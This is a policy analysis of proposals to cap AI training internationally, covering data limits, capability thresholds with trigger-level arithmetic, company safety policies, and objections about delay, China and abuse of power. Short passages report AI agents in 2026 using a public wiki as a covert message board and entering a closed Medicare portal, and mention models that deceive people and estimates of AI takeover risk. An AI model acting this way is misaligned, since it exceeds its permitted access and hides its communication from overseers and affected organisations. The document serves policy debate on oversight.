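Repetition creates another loophole. A developer can train a model on the same 10 billion tokens ten times, for a total of 100 billion tokens of training, but a rule that covered only distinct text would count just 10 billion. Models usually learn less from repeated text than from new text, but they still learn something, so counting every pass is safer.

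The drafters should classify synthetic data by its content, regardless of who or what wrote it. Otherwise a company could have a model paraphrase a banned textbook and train on the paraphrase. Distillation is harder to regulate, because a student model may learn more from its teacher than a reader would notice in any one answer. A strict rule would restrict everything written by a teacher model that has restricted knowledge. That would disqualify nearly all of today's large models as teachers, since they learned from the open web.

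A milder rule would allow distillation from teachers that have lost the restricted knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites an experiment that offers some support. A student trained from scratch on the outputs of a model that had "unlearned" certain material matched a model trained only on harmless data. Under this rule, inspectors would have to examine the teacher's history as well as the student's.

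Negotiators could instead count the FLOP used to train on restricted material. For the example model, training on 100 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. This measure accounts for model size and applies to both pre-training and post-training. The developer would still have to label the data correctly before anyone could calculate the total.

### Why counting tokens fails in post-training

In reinforcement learning, the model writes most of the text it learns from. Suppose a company buys 50,000 tasks in a restricted skill, each described in 2,000 tokens. The descriptions total 100 million tokens, a thousandth of the allowance in the example. If the model makes 1,000 attempts at each task and writes 20,000 tokens per attempt, it produces a trillion tokens, which is all of the reinforcement learning in the example run. A cap that counted only the supplied text would miss almost all of this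 training.

Counting the attempts too would put the company ten times over its allowance. The practice would take 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about 13 times as much as the permitted text. These totals measure how heavily the company trained, but not how much the model learned, which depends on the difficulty of the tasks and on what the scoring rule rewards. A cap on episodes (complete attempts at a task) would be even weaker, because the company in this example could halve its 50 million episodes by making each task twice as long.

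A rule for post-training should therefore start with the skill an environment rewards, as the whole-lab inspection proposal does. It should use FLOP only to limit how much a model may practice in a capped subject.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, would measure the model instead. In November 2026 he proposed that developers commit to common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. do Rosario (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*, reports that he named no initial limit or start date. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

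perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Pachocki's limits would apply to AI development in general, but negotiators could adapt the measure to a data limit by testing models on secret samples of restricted text. An unusually low perplexity would suggest that the developer had trained on restricted text. Perplexity would be a poor check on reinforcement learning, however, because a model can get much better at a task without getting better at predicting documents about it.

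### Software and AI research

The proposals are most convincing for subjects such as pathogen design, which few customers need. Programming is different because customers want many of the same skills that make a model dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) uses strong coding ability as its example of the conflict between safety and usefulness, because it is highly valuable in ordinary work but can also help with attacks on computer systems. Coding is also a large part of AI research, where people spend much of their time writing programs, running experiments and finding out why they failed.

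The 0.5 per cent cap suits this category poorly. If a tenth of the example's pre-training data were computer code, the cap would remove 95 per cent of that code and ruin the model as a programming assistant. If the cap applied only to machine-learning papers, it would remove nothing, because half a million papers of 10,000 tokens each would use only a twentieth of the allowance.

Negotiators could turn the list of restricted research in *Article VIII* into a rule for training environments based on what earns points. An environment that gives points for training a better model with the same computing power would count as AI research, and one that gives points for fixing a bug in accounting software would not. This rule would be narrower and clearer than a ban on "AI research", and inspectors could apply it by reading the scoring program.

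Some cases would still be hard to classify. Faster code for multiplying large matrices helps weather forecasters, but it also makes AI training cheaper. A commenter on MacAskill's article doubted that anyone could draw a bright line around AI that meaningfully automates AI research. The treaty could list such cases individually, but companies would have a strong interest in getting their best-selling skills listed as unrestricted.

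The larger doubt is whether separating subjects in training also separates the abilities in the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats as open questions whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from data that a filter has approved, and whether filtering one domain harms another. A model trained without a capability may also acquire it through tools such as online retrieval, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes.

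Excluding machine-learning papers from training data could lose much of its benefit if a model can read them later, since most of them are free online. The model would still have the engineering skill needed to use them, because customers pay for that skill. MacAskill's plan depends on companies making major profits from AI that cannot do AI research. If the best programming models turn out to be capable AI researchers once they have read the literature, an agreement would have to restrict programming ability itself, and the companies would lose much of what made a selective limit acceptable to them.

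## The case for stopping training at a tested level of capability

Supporters of capability thresholds would restrict dangerous skills directly, because neither a data limit nor a cap on total FLOP reliably keeps such skills out of a model. Testers would measure what a model can do, and the same rule would apply however the developer had trained it.

Such a rule would also place little burden on developers until the danger appeared. A company could train a model of any size on any data, as long as testers kept finding it below the threshold. Governments that disagree about the danger could therefore accept the same text. A government that expects AI systems to take over AI research soon would want the protection, and one that thinks this is decades away would expect never to have to stop anything. IFP makes a similar point about American policy: people disagree about slowing down partly because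 they predict different levels of automation, so a concrete threshold might let them compromise. Such a compromise would be harder under the MIRI draft, because its ceiling would ban the largest training runs from the first day.

MIRI objects that by the time tests reveal a dangerous ability, the model already exists and someone could steal it. Supporters can answer by requiring developers to stop training at a lower test score, called the trigger level, before the model reaches the dangerous threshold. How much lower depends on how fast models improve and how well testers can measure their abilities.

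### From coordinated pausing to if-then rules

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed that if a test finds a dangerous ability in a model, its developer should stop training that model and any similar ones, restrict access to similar models already in use, and stop publishing related research. Other developers would hear about the result and do the same. The first developer would then contain the model, find out why it failed and add safeguards. Developers would resume only after reaching a safety threshold, which Alaga and Schuett thought should probably be stricter than the one that started the pause.

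"Coordinated Pausing" compares four ways to organize a pause among AI companies after a model fails a test: public pressure alone, a contract between companies, a single auditor for all of them, and a law. It finds the single auditor especially promising, since an auditor would apply the same tests to everyone and could pass on a warning without companies having to make a deal that might break antitrust law. The paper leaves open where the danger threshold should be and what makes two models "similar". The lack of a definition of similarity would cause trouble in a treaty, because a Chinese company might have to stop work after an American model failed a test.

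By 2024 the idea had taken a milder form, in which developers pause only if safeguards aren't ready. Karnofsky (2024) describes if-then commitments, under which a model with a certain capability must have certain safeguards, and the developer delays its release if necessary. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives an example about weapons of mass destruction, in which models with a "tripwire capability" need extra protections and other models avoid the expense.

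IFP's plan has the same if-then form. If risky kinds of automated AI research cross set thresholds, staff and computing power would shift to safer uses, which could include serving customers and strengthening society's defenses. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, to write the guidelines in advance, and would use the new dialogue with China to develop matching ones.

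This is a cautious threshold, since crossing it would only lead officials to consider shifting resources. IFP does not think that automation justifies shifting them yet, and it expects that AI could still improve much faster than today under such a plan. A government worried about uncontrolled acceleration would probably want a firmer consequence, but officials who would reject a binding stop might accept guidelines.

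### The AI Futures Project's four options

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published firmer proposals in *How to pace the US frontier* soon after the employees' letter. The post defines pacing as controlling when AI systems above a specified capability level are developed, and sets out four options for the US government.

| Option | Rule | Example | Use of capability tests |
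|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies stop improving frontier models, including unreleased ones | All computing power goes to serving customers | Help decide when to begin |
| Compute shares | Minimum shares of computing power go to customers and to published safety research | 70% and 25% | Show whether the shares need to change |
| Older models for AI research | Only models that finished training some time ago may help with AI research | 9 months | A score limit could replace the age limit |
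| Risk ceiling | Independent assessors estimate the risk from each company's work | Less than 1% existential risk a month | Contribute to the estimate |

The project would generally introduce the options in this order, from easiest to hardest, but would choose only one of the middle two. The pause is a stopgap that needs little preparation, although companies could generate training data beforehand and use it as soon as the pause ended.

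Under the compute shares, a company would have 5 per cent of its computing power left for improving its models. It could try to pass off additional capability research as safety work, and auditors would find this hard to detect because most research mixes the two. The project would therefore require companies to publish the results and most of the code from their safety share, so a company that cheated would be paying for research its competitors could use.

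The age limit would have little effect while models improved slowly and a large effect if they began to improve quickly, so people who doubt that AI research will accelerate might accept it. The public would also use a new model before the company could use it to develop the next one.

The project considers the risk ceiling the best option if assessors can do the job well. Unlike a limit on computing power, it would reward a company for choosing a safer but less efficient design. But the risk it would allow is alarming. In the project's example, regulation cuts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover from 75 to about 40 per cent, which works out at roughly 1 per cent a month for each of three companies. If all three used their full allowance, the combined risk would pass 40 per cent in about 17 months. Nobody has a reliable way to measure such a risk, and a hostile government could use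 the assessments to punish a company it disliked. A score on an agreed test is a cruder measure of danger, but two rival governments could check it more easily.

The project would use a capability threshold to decide when to start, although none of the four options consists only of a threshold. It is confident that aggressive pacing should begin roughly when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median estimates for when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about starting sooner, but all support trials of moderate pacing now.

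The project expects the same options to work for an international agreement, given more inspection and more time to negotiate. A pause without preparation might require each country to shut down most of its AI chips, because neither could quickly check how the other was using its chips. But an agreement could provide years of extra time, compared with perhaps one year if the United States paused alone.

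### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Enforcing a threshold requires someone who can test models before training is finished. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants evaluators embedded in each laboratory to examine training methods as well as finished models, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. The Indian Express interview with Poe Zhao describes the accompanying checkpoints, which would take effect when a model showed specified dangerous capabilities. China's current rules give no outside evaluator a continuing role during development.

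Amodei's reasons for changing his mind support a trigger based on capability. He thinks the 2023 calls to pause AI made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Today's models can act on their own and deceive people, so researchers could use a delay to study how to prevent this. If he is right, a month of delay is more useful when models are closer to being dangerous. A fixed FLOP ceiling cannot time the delay this way.

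In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems building their successors, and pacing. Pacing means setting capability thresholds with matching safeguards, which he prefers to limits on computing power. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he proposes no specific values.

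Amodei's proposed speed limit is a legally required waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which safety work with the new model could continue. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic is itself trying a 14-day waiting period, less than a quarter of the proposed minimum.

He rejects a general pause, and a company could exceed any of his thresholds by improving its safeguards enough. Some critics want a limit that nobody may exceed. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". This stricter position would still need a test to determine which systems are too powerful.

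Getting evaluators full access is already difficult. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that OpenAI promised to match the commitment to embedded evaluators. But thezvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property. An American company that withholds access from American evaluators is unlikely to give more to evaluators China helped choose.

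### Writing a threshold

A usable threshold needs eight parts. The table shows how they fit together in a hypothetical threshold for automated AI research, with invented numbers.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Harm | Dangerous abilities appear faster than governments can respond |
| Required ability | Completing a month of AI research without human help |
| Test | Secret research projects that skilled people have already completed and timed |
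| Score at the threshold | Success on half of the projects that take a person 160 hours |
| Trigger level | Success on half of the projects that take a person 57 hours |
| Testing interval | Two months, with extra tests at set points in training |
| Consequence | The developer stops training the model, and both governments learn the result |
| Restart condition | The developer's safeguards pass a stricter set of tests |

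Drafters should begin with the harm they want to prevent, because it determines which abilities matter. According to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), automated AI research could leave governments too little time to respond and let stolen models keep improving themselves. The relevant ability is therefore doing AI research independently, since a model that only answers questions about machine learning wouldn't cause these harms.

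Among IFP's other illustrations, a cyber threshold might be an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used encryption system, and a biological one might be someone using an AI system to design and make an effective weapon for less than a set cost. IFP also mentions a limit on how quickly models improve, or on the damage caused by incidents in which a model acts against its developer's wishes. Everyone would recognize the dangers in the encryption and weapon examples, but by the time a model could do these things, it would be too late to trigger a halt. An agreement would need easier tests that a model would pass some time before it reached either capability.

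Choosing those tests is harder than choosing the harm. Scholefield and colleagues cite Luca Righetti's argument that a model is probably safe in that respect if it cannot answer difficult biology questions, but is not necessarily dangerous if it can. He would first imagine evidence that would persuade any policymaker, such as a randomized trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with the model's help, and then work back to a practical test. For the research example, the closest equivalent is to see whether the model can finish real projects. Testers would have to keep the projects secret so that developers could not train on them.

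The rule must also set the success rate that counts as reaching the threshold. A company can run a model many times and keep the best result, so a model that succeeds half the time may be nearly as useful as one that always succeeds. If the threshold were success on 90 per cent of the 160-hour projects, a company could train a considerably stronger model before reaching it.

### How far below the threshold to stop

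The trigger level must allow for two things: how much a model may improve before the next test, and how much ability the testers may have missed. If ability grows at a steady rate,

trigger level ÷ threshold = 1 ÷ (m × 2^(t/d))

Here m is the factor by which testers may underestimate the model's ability, t is the time between tests, and d is the time in which ability doubles. Suppose ability doubles every four months, tests take place every two months, and testers may underestimate ability by a factor of two. Ability grows by a factor of 2^(2/4), or about 1.41, between tests. Multiplying this by the possible twofold error gives about 2.83, so the trigger must be at 1 ÷ 2.83, or about 35 per cent, of the threshold.

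With a threshold of 160 hours, training would have to stop once a model scored about 57 hours. A model that scored 56 hours could continue training. In the worst case, its true level would already be 112 hours and would reach about 158 hours by the next test, just below the threshold.

The doubling time is uncertain. IFP cites METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) for the estimate that the length of software tasks models can complete doubles roughly every seven months. That is close to METR's long-run trend since 2019, but METR's figure for the period since 2024 was 89 days. METR later found that correcting its method cut recent models' results by up to 20 per cent. Also in 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave a doubling time of 4.2 months, using a stricter success rate, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave roughly four months.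 The table keeps the two-month interval and the possible error of a factor of two.

| Doubling time | Trigger as share of threshold | Trigger in the example | Early stop if the test is accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 41% | 66 hours | 9 months |
| 4 months | 35% | 57 hours | 6 months |
| 89 days | 31% | 50 hours | 5 months |
| 1 month (hypothetical) | 12.5% | 20 hours | 3 months |

The last column shows how much earlier the safety margin would make developers stop. With a four-month doubling time, a developer whose model was measured accurately would have to stop about six months before the model reached the threshold. Two of those months come from the testing interval, and four from the chance that testers missed half of the model's ability. Monthly testing would let the developer continue for one more month, while removing the possible error would allow four more. Companies would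 therefore have a reason to help testers bring out everything a model can do, provided the agreement set a higher trigger for developers who could show that the remaining error was small.

The margin also gives inspectors time to catch a violator. For similar reasons, the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran limited uranium enrichment to keep the country about a year away from having enough material for a bomb. In the AI example, someone who secretly continued training at the trigger level would need six months to reach the threshold at the usual pace, or only two if the model was already twice as capable as its score suggested.

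The formula relies on published doubling times, which describe progress from one model to the next across the industry, but a single model can improve much faster during training. The example run from earlier sections uses 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning. At the speed assumed for its ten thousand chips, this takes less than five days, so the whole stage could fall between two tests. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests reports at regular intervals, at set increases in computing power, and whenever developers detect a worrying ability. An agreement could schedule tests in the same way, with at least one before reinforcement learning, several during it and one at the end. The drafters would then need to know the largest jump in capability that can occur between two saved copies, which they cannot learn from the industry trend.

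Even a 57-hour trigger would need harder tests than the best-known ones available, because METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Growth in software skills may also be a poor guide to growth in other abilities. Each threshold needs its own doubling time, and for an ability such as designing pathogens, the available figures may be little more than guesses.

### Stopping and starting again

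The agreement has to specify what stops when a model reaches the trigger. Halting only that model would let its developer start a nearly identical one, so Alaga and Schuett include similar models. The agreement could count a model as similar if it shares any of the first model's parameters, training data or methods, and require a new test for it. Meanwhile, the company could keep earning money by using its computing power to serve customers, as the AI Futures Project suggests. But the project also warns that an international pause could leave large amounts of computing power available for a sudden burst of training if the agreement collapsed.

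Waiting does not make a model less capable, so the condition for restarting training has to measure something other than ability. A developer could remove the dangerous skill and repeat the test, or keep the skill and show that thieves could not steal the model and that staff could detect and stop harmful behavior. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* would require a positive argument that the next stage is safe before work continues. This requirement puts the burden of proof on the developer, which knows the model best but also gains most from restarting.

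Who decides when training can restart is just as important. If the United States and China both had to consent, either could keep the other's companies stopped indefinitely. Both governments would face pressure to restart early if each decided for its own companies. Amodei's waiting period suggests a compromise for a treaty, in which the stop has a fixed length and ends automatically unless a joint body extends it. The stop would have to last long enough for developers to build real safeguards, and nobody yet knows how long that would take.

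### What company thresholds show

AI companies' own policies already contain most of the structure of a capability limit. METR found that these policies combine capability thresholds with protection against theft, limits on how people can use a model, and conditions for halting its release. They show that companies can define thresholds, test for them and publish the results, but offer much less evidence that companies will halt training or release when a model reaches one.

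GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case. In September 2026, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that it was the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity under its own safety policy. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the model's full abilities.

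It is encouraging that OpenAI publicly declared that its own valuable product had crossed a dangerous threshold, but the declaration led only to safeguards. If these work, they protect against customers who want to attack computer networks while letting everyone else use the model. They offer less protection if someone steals the model, because, as the Carnegie Endowment points out, a person with its parameters can undo its training to refuse harmful requests. A treaty meant to prevent an ability from existing would need to stop training well before the Critical level. If the aim is only to prevent misuse, safeguards may be enough, and governments would be more likely to agree to them.

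Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to promise a pause in development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026 and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The policy still requires more safeguards as models reach certain thresholds. Nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic delayed its next flagship model on its own, and Mynavi News reports that it will extend the delay if security and alignment have not improved enough by January. But no rival can hold Anthropic to that commitment, and the company will judge for itself whether the improvements are sufficient.

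One explanation is that companies will accept a costly stop only if their rivals must stop too. A less generous explanation is that they prefer to avoid binding promises whatever their rivals do, in which case a reciprocal agreement would also need outside enforcement. Either way, a promise that depends on a competitor's position is a weak basis for a threshold. IFP mentions one modest precedent for a wider arrangement, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which both American and Chinese companies signed in Seoul in 2024.

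A reciprocal limit could stop only the developer whose model reached the trigger, or it could stop every developer as soon as one model did. Under the first rule, the leading company would wait while others caught up, and each would stop at the same level. This would probably appeal more to China than to the United States, whose lead the AI Futures Project puts at about four to eight months. Under the second rule, which Alaga and Schuett propose for similar models, the United States would keep its lead, and an American test result would hold Chinese companies at a lower level. Negotiators would have to choose between these rules before the exact trigger score mattered much to either side.

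## The case against binding international limits on training

Any limit on training would delay some AI models, and a binding treaty would make the delay hard to reverse. Opponents argue that delay is harmful in itself, that it may benefit a rival, that governments or leading companies may abuse control over training, and that other measures could reduce the danger with fewer drawbacks. These arguments depend on different premises, so one can fail while the others hold.

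### The cost of delay

Amodei began his career as a biologist looking for treatments for major diseases, and moved to AI because he came to think it would speed up that work. If he is right, people will die waiting for treatments that a limit delays. A limit would also delay improvements in computer security. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, reports that the Firefox browser team used the company's Mythos Preview model to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

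Nobody knows how large these losses would be, but a rough calculation shows how much a limit would have to reduce the risk of human extinction to outweigh them. Suppose better AI would save 5 million lives a year and a limit delays it by three years, so that 15 million people die who would have lived. With 8 billion people alive, the limit saves more lives than are lost to the delay if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 15 million ÷ 8 billion, or about 0.2 percentage points. If AI would prevent every death, about 60 million a year, the limit would have to lower the chance by a little over 2 points. Counting economic growth would raise both thresholds, and counting future generations would lower them. A short delay is therefore a bad choice mainly for people who think the risk is tiny or that a limit would barely reduce it.

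One objection to binding limits is that a pause could become permanent. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, LessWrong contributor wolajacy (2026) argues that AI advances through better chips, which take a long time to develop, and rising investment, which depends on momentum. In wolajacy's view, a pause would probably frighten investors away, restarting would be difficult, and never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

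Katja Grace (2026) replies in *Live disagreements with people around me* that the harm from too much regulation is tiny compared with the harm from too little. She also thinks people are unlikely to forget about a technology this valuable. Her reply is more convincing about whether development would resume than about when. A halt lasting decades, which the MIRI draft allows for, could plausibly drive investors away. A 90-day waiting period, or a ban on pathogen data that does not restrict cancer research, seems unlikely to do so.

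Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether moderate limits would cause much delay. Racing ahead also causes delays, and OpenAI has lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. He would slow research but let companies keep selling their existing models, so hospitals and security teams would lose only the improvements that faster research would have brought.

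### The fear of losing to China

Anthropic argues in a paper that whoever builds the most capable AI will shape the rules for it, and that the Chinese Communist Party would use such systems for automated repression and military advantage. The paper describes two versions of 2028. In one, the United States has tightened its chip controls and blocked distillation, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the other, it has not closed the loopholes, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and Chinese military hackers have gained more access to critical infrastructure. Anthropic adds that a close race would push companies to release models without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate.

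The paper does not oppose a treaty. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts and expects them to go best when the United States is far ahead. President Trump takes a harder line. When a reporter asked him in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, he said he wanted to keep the American lead because "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes Trump's former AI czar, David Sacks, who put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

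This objection applies directly to the United States slowing down alone. A treaty would slow China too, so opponents would need a further premise to argue against one. They could argue that China would cheat without being caught, or that the United States would lose its lead even if both countries complied. A shared ceiling would let the country behind catch up, so a lead of 12 to 24 months could not last long.

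Some people doubt that the United States and China are racing toward the same goal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through industry and public services, and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. If Chan is right, Beijing has less reason to cheat on a limit on frontier AI, although its policy could change. *China won't win the AI race*, another LessWrong post, mentions the more basic objection that winning the race to build the most advanced systems is no advantage if nobody can control them.

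Another reply is that a pause can be conditional. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a company that stops training, tries to persuade others to stop too, and resumes if they do not. A country could do the same and lose only the time it spent waiting. But the decision to resume would depend on ambiguous evidence about what rivals were doing, and Irving admits that companies rarely act on such evidence.

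### What an American slowdown would do to Chinese AI

A December 2026 analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk examines what would happen to Chinese AI if the United States slowed down. It estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not follow American work.

The author describes Chinese companies as "drafting" behind American ones, like cyclists who save energy by riding behind a leader. Drafting includes distillation, using stolen secrets and adopting methods that American companies have already shown to work. Chinese companies can also wait a few months and buy the same training environments for much less.

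The smaller estimate comes mainly from Epoch AI, which finds an average lag of about seven months. The larger one starts from IFP's estimate that leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. Based on how capability has grown with computing power, IFP would expect that advantage to give the American companies a 13-month lead. It estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months.

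The analysis then considers two kinds of slowdown. In the first, the United States restricts what companies use to make progress, for example by capping computing power or the use of AI in AI research. The author expects the United States to lose a good part of its lead this way, but probably not all of it, because each step in capability takes a multiple of the computing power needed for the previous one. In the second, companies develop models at full speed but test them for longer before release. If they held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to copy models six months older, so the American lead would probably last and might grow.

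The 16-to-1 estimate gives a rough idea of the loss in the first scenario. Sixteen is four doublings, so if every doubling counts equally, each is worth 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months. The table shows what happens if American companies give up part of their computing power and Chinese companies keep all of theirs.

| American computing power kept | Advantage | Lead without drafting | Lead if drafting recovers half | Lead if drafting recovers 6.5 months |
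|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 to 1 | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 to 1 | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
| A quarter | 4 to 1 | 6.5 months | 3.3 months | None |

Under these assumptions, American companies could give up half their computing power and still be ahead. They could give up three quarters and keep some lead if Chinese companies gain less when there is less to copy, as the ChinaTalk author expects. The table does not cover a ban on automated AI research, which could shrink the lead much more if that research is about to speed up progress.

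The inputs are uncertain too. Parrack puts the national advantage in computing power at 9 to 1, which by the same formula gives a lead of only about ten months without drafting. The 2025 Astral Codex Ten essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. Epoch dates models by their public release, although American companies often use their best models internally for months beforehand. The ChinaTalk article would add two months to the lead to account for this, but its headline estimates don't include them.

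The evidence on distillation is especially thin, and IFP relies partly on a few experiments by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports a similar estimate from Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, who thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* disputes distillation's importance, describing it as only a shortcut to useful post-training data. On that view, Chinese companies that lost access to American models would have to find or make other data, but might not fall far behind.

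Chinese companies may already be losing some of this help. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defenses have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts the advanced chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that these rented chips supply about a fifth of China's AI computing power, and doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot could go from a major release every six months to less than one a year if it lost all its overseas computing power. If both measures work, the American lead will grow, but an American slowdown would then do less to hold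 China back because Chinese companies would already be copying less.

Even with these doubts, the analysis weakens Sacks's claim that the United States cannot spare a month, as well as the claim that slowing down requires a treaty. It concludes that the United States could regulate without one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, disagrees because he thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. The United States can probably manage alone if a few months of extra safety work are enough, but it would need China's cooperation for a slowdown as long as the one Lifland thinks is necessary.

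Better estimates of the US lead over China may not change many minds in Washington. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people there how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. People who doubt the capability figures point instead to China's talent, electricity or data. Qian finds these advantages overstated. For example, of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025. If no lead ever feels large enough, people can always argue that the US should get further ahead before it slows down.

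### Who would control training

Smaller companies fear that a slowdown would protect the leaders. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, which is backed by the United Arab Emirates, says in WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) that whoever has the strongest model when a freeze begins would dominate the market. He estimates that his institute's model is about six months behind the best. Cohere's co-founder Nick Frosst objects to a "blanket, privately coordinated slowdown" for similar reasons. Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that an agreement among the companies to slow down violates antitrust law.

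These objections are strongest against a private deal that holds every company at its current level. A public rule that set the same limit for everyone would let Bellamy's institute keep training until it caught up. Compliance costs would still be a problem, since large companies can more easily pay for inspectors, records and lawyers. Large companies would also have more influence over technical standards, whoever formally wrote them.

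Governments could also abuse the power, and recent American practice gives opponents some evidence. In June 2026, under pressure from the Trump administration, OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 models only to organizations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said this should not become the long-term default. MacCarthy's *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026) describes the government's use of export controls as a de facto licensing system and a "kill switch" for American models. Other countries now have reason to fear that a model they depend on could suddenly become unavailable for undisclosed security or foreign policy reasons.

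The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) warns that an international regime could also import foreign restrictions on what AI systems may say. This problem is more serious for data limits than for a ceiling on total FLOP, which applies equally to every subject. Once officials can enforce a list of forbidden data categories, a government could press to add political material. Requiring both Washington and Beijing to approve additions would help, but each could then refuse a legitimate change until it got something else it wanted.

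Supporters of limits can reply that governments already use such powers without a treaty, and that an agreement with published criteria, a narrow purpose and a right of appeal might leave officials less discretion than they have now. But that would hold only if states obeyed the agreement when it was inconvenient, which these opponents doubt.

### Cheaper ways to reduce the danger

Few of these opponents reject every rule. Trump comes close. He told Pacific leaders in November 2026 that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports. But he has also said that some regulation is needed, without specifying any. The Blaze's column accepts demands for safer systems and rejects only limits on the pace of development. Amodei opposes a halt to training but wants a legal speed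 limit.

MacCarthy instead proposes testing models before release. A neutral body would set standards for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control, and authorized auditors would certify models against them. The United States could apply the rule to Chinese open models by requiring websites that host them to check for a certificate. According to the Associated Press's *The problem with slowing down AI*, Amodei thinks joint testing would be easier to negotiate than a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, but harder than a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses.

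Release rules are less burdensome than training limits only if approval is quick. The Washington Post's *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test* reports that American officials have already delayed new models by several weeks. The larger problem is that a model can do harm before its release, which a rule that applies only at release would not prevent. The Hugging Face break-in began in a test environment, and Parrack lists other such incidents from the summer of 2026. For example, OpenAI's agents used a German wiki about software as a message board and got into an Australian Medicare portal that was closed to the public. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations of such activity.

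Better security inside AI companies might have prevented it, and would also make models harder to steal. But Parrack thinks companies are not on track to withstand attacks by a foreign state, and cites a 2024 RAND report in support. He sees slower development as a way to give them time to improve their security, so he treats security as a reason for limits rather than a substitute for them.

Others would rely on voluntary standards. Londoño (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls a voluntary commitment between the White House and leading AI companies "in many ways a positive step". Companies can adopt such standards without waiting for China and change them quickly when they turn out to be wrong, but they can also drop them, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

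Society could also prepare for powerful AI instead of delaying it. The Firefox repairs are the best example, because each bug fix protects users from attackers using any AI model, including a stolen or Chinese one. Preparation works when defenders get the new tools first and can act on what they find. Software companies can send out a repair within days, but hospitals and laboratories would need much longer to prepare for a new pathogen.

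## Whether leaving data out keeps a capability out

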